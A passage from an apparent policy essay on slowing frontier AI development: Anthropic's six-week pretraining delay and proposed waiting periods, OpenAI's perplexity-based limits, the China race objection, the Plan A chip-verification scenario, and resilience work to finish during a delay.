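On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

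The AI Futures Project's model estimates that the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities has a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the company can start in January with better methods. If defenders protect half of the remaining vulnerable systems every four months, as in the earlier illustration, they would protect between 1 and 2 per cent of them in two or three days. Better security for the weights could help the public more than the delay does, by making theft less likely.

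As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice as AI research speeds up would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait delays progress more than the longer pretraining pause does because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

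Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for that are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In two months, the defenders in the illustration would protect 29 per cent of the remaining systems. The estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but the estimated gap between the waiting period and the pretraining pause is so large that the waiting period is probably the stronger of the two.

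A waiting period also has an advantage for resilience over a training pause, because the new model already exists and the rule forbids only using it to build more capable models. During those 60 to 90 days, the company could let vetted defenders use the model to search hospital and power-grid software for flaws.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different approach in November. AI companies would adopt common limits and not cross each one until they had reached a set standard in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text divided into *N* pieces,

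log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely pieces, and the recent model among 2.1. Pachocki says that transformative skills in hacking and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8, so small changes on this scale can matter a lot.

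Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits of this kind on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence can exceed human ability, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the piece, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but not if an outside body does.

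Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan accepts that the measure is an excellent research tool, but objects that it covers only pretraining and misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards them for good answers. According to Lorica's summary, Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

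OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 illustrate the problem. According to Lorica, they had roughly the same pretraining score but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. If those capability scores are on Epoch AI's index, the 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI makes a similar objection to policies based on computing power, because different training methods produce different levels of capability from the same amount of computation.

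Kaplan's objections are a convincing argument against using perplexity alone. A limit could combine perplexity with tests of the finished model and estimates of how much research AI is doing. But more measures would give companies more to argue about, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* already predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get all its rivals to agree.

### "If we slow down, China wins"

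The most common objection to any of these limits is that they would hand the lead to China. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he wants stricter chip controls to protect it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and lists three bills that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

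Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, and a compulsory waiting period that delayed American companies by up to five months could use up most of it. The objection is therefore weak against short delays and much stronger against long ones that only American companies observe.

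A delay that only one country observes can also hurt defenders. Suppose Chinese open-weight models trail American closed models by four months and progress independently. If American companies delay by six weeks, the gap shrinks to about two and a half months, so defenders have less time with the best models before attackers get something similar. If Chinese developers depend on copying American methods, their models also arrive six weeks later, and defenders keep the full four months.

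*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), a joint essay with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, treats the objection as a problem of trust. It compares the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters must all cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. For example, if a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, slowing down alone is worth 0, and racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, then a country should slow down when it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections can raise its confidence above that level.

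This works only if both countries prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If racing while the other slows down were worth 12, a country would do better to race even if it completely trusted the other to slow down. People with the race view who expect a permanent advantage and aren't very worried about accidents see the payoffs that way. Inspections could make cheating harder but would not change their minds.

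Landemore and Tang also argue that evaluators who work for AI companies and use those companies' risk thresholds cannot reassure a foreign government. They want a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. An assembly could add legitimacy to a decision to slow AI development, but it would still need inspectors to find out what was happening in a Chinese data centre.

### Plan A

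Lifland's group thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. It wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but move only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

The group's preferred agreement is part of Plan A, a scenario that runs to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how it would work without trust:

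1. The United States and China make chip designers and factories sell AI chips only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where equipment that would take one to two years to develop lets each country see what the other is doing.
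4. They set a shared ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and spend roughly ten years using that AI to work on alignment.

China might agree because it has similar fears about AI and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The two governments have taken a much smaller step by setting up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

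Political tension could end the agreement, as happened with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A country could also train a dangerous model on the 1.5 per cent of chips that nobody found, though the group estimates that the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way.

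Better training methods make hidden chips more useful. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two thirds a year, then in less than four years 1.5 per cent of today's chips could do what all of them can do now. That could be enough to make a model that helps terrorists, though it would not be a decisive advantage. Alexander accepts that an agreement of this kind becomes impossible once ordinary university hardware can train dangerous AI. Even Plan A therefore needs resilience against given capabilities as the computing needed to reach them falls.

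Plan A would give governments time for almost everything on the resilience agenda, including replacing hospital equipment and training regulators. But it would weaken the part of the agenda that spreads out control. People everywhere could use the approved models, but a hospital could not count on running powerful AI on its own chips. Two governments would control the supply, so a mistake or abuse by either could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could hardly accept this as a no-regret policy, though it might become the better option if several of the triggers above had occurred.

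### Defences to finish during a delay

Anthropic's stated reasons for its six-week delay concern work inside the company. Schools and water companies would need a list of their own, with someone responsible for each item and a test of whether it is finished. The length of the delay decides what can go on the list:

| Real delay | Work to finish | Evidence that it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Give vetted defenders the new model and report the worst flaws it finds | Maintainers confirm the flaws and start on fixes |
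| 3 months | Install those fixes in hospitals and utilities, and buy respirators for essential workers | Inspectors check a random sample of sites |
| 1 year | Bring the new US policy on DNA screening fully into force and practise running essential services without AI | Test orders for dangerous DNA fail, and hospitals get through a day without AI |
| Several years | Replace equipment that nobody can patch, improve ventilation and build national outbreak detection | Health authorities spot a simulated outbreak in time |

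The limits that companies have proposed so far depend on how well people can monitor AI. A government could add conditions from this list, so that a model with new hacking skills stayed private until, say, 80 per cent of hospitals had installed the relevant fixes. The developer would then have a commercial reason to help hospitals that can't afford the work. The rule would need an end date, or one slow health system could delay a useful model indefinitely. Attackers may also get an open-weight equivalent in the meantime.
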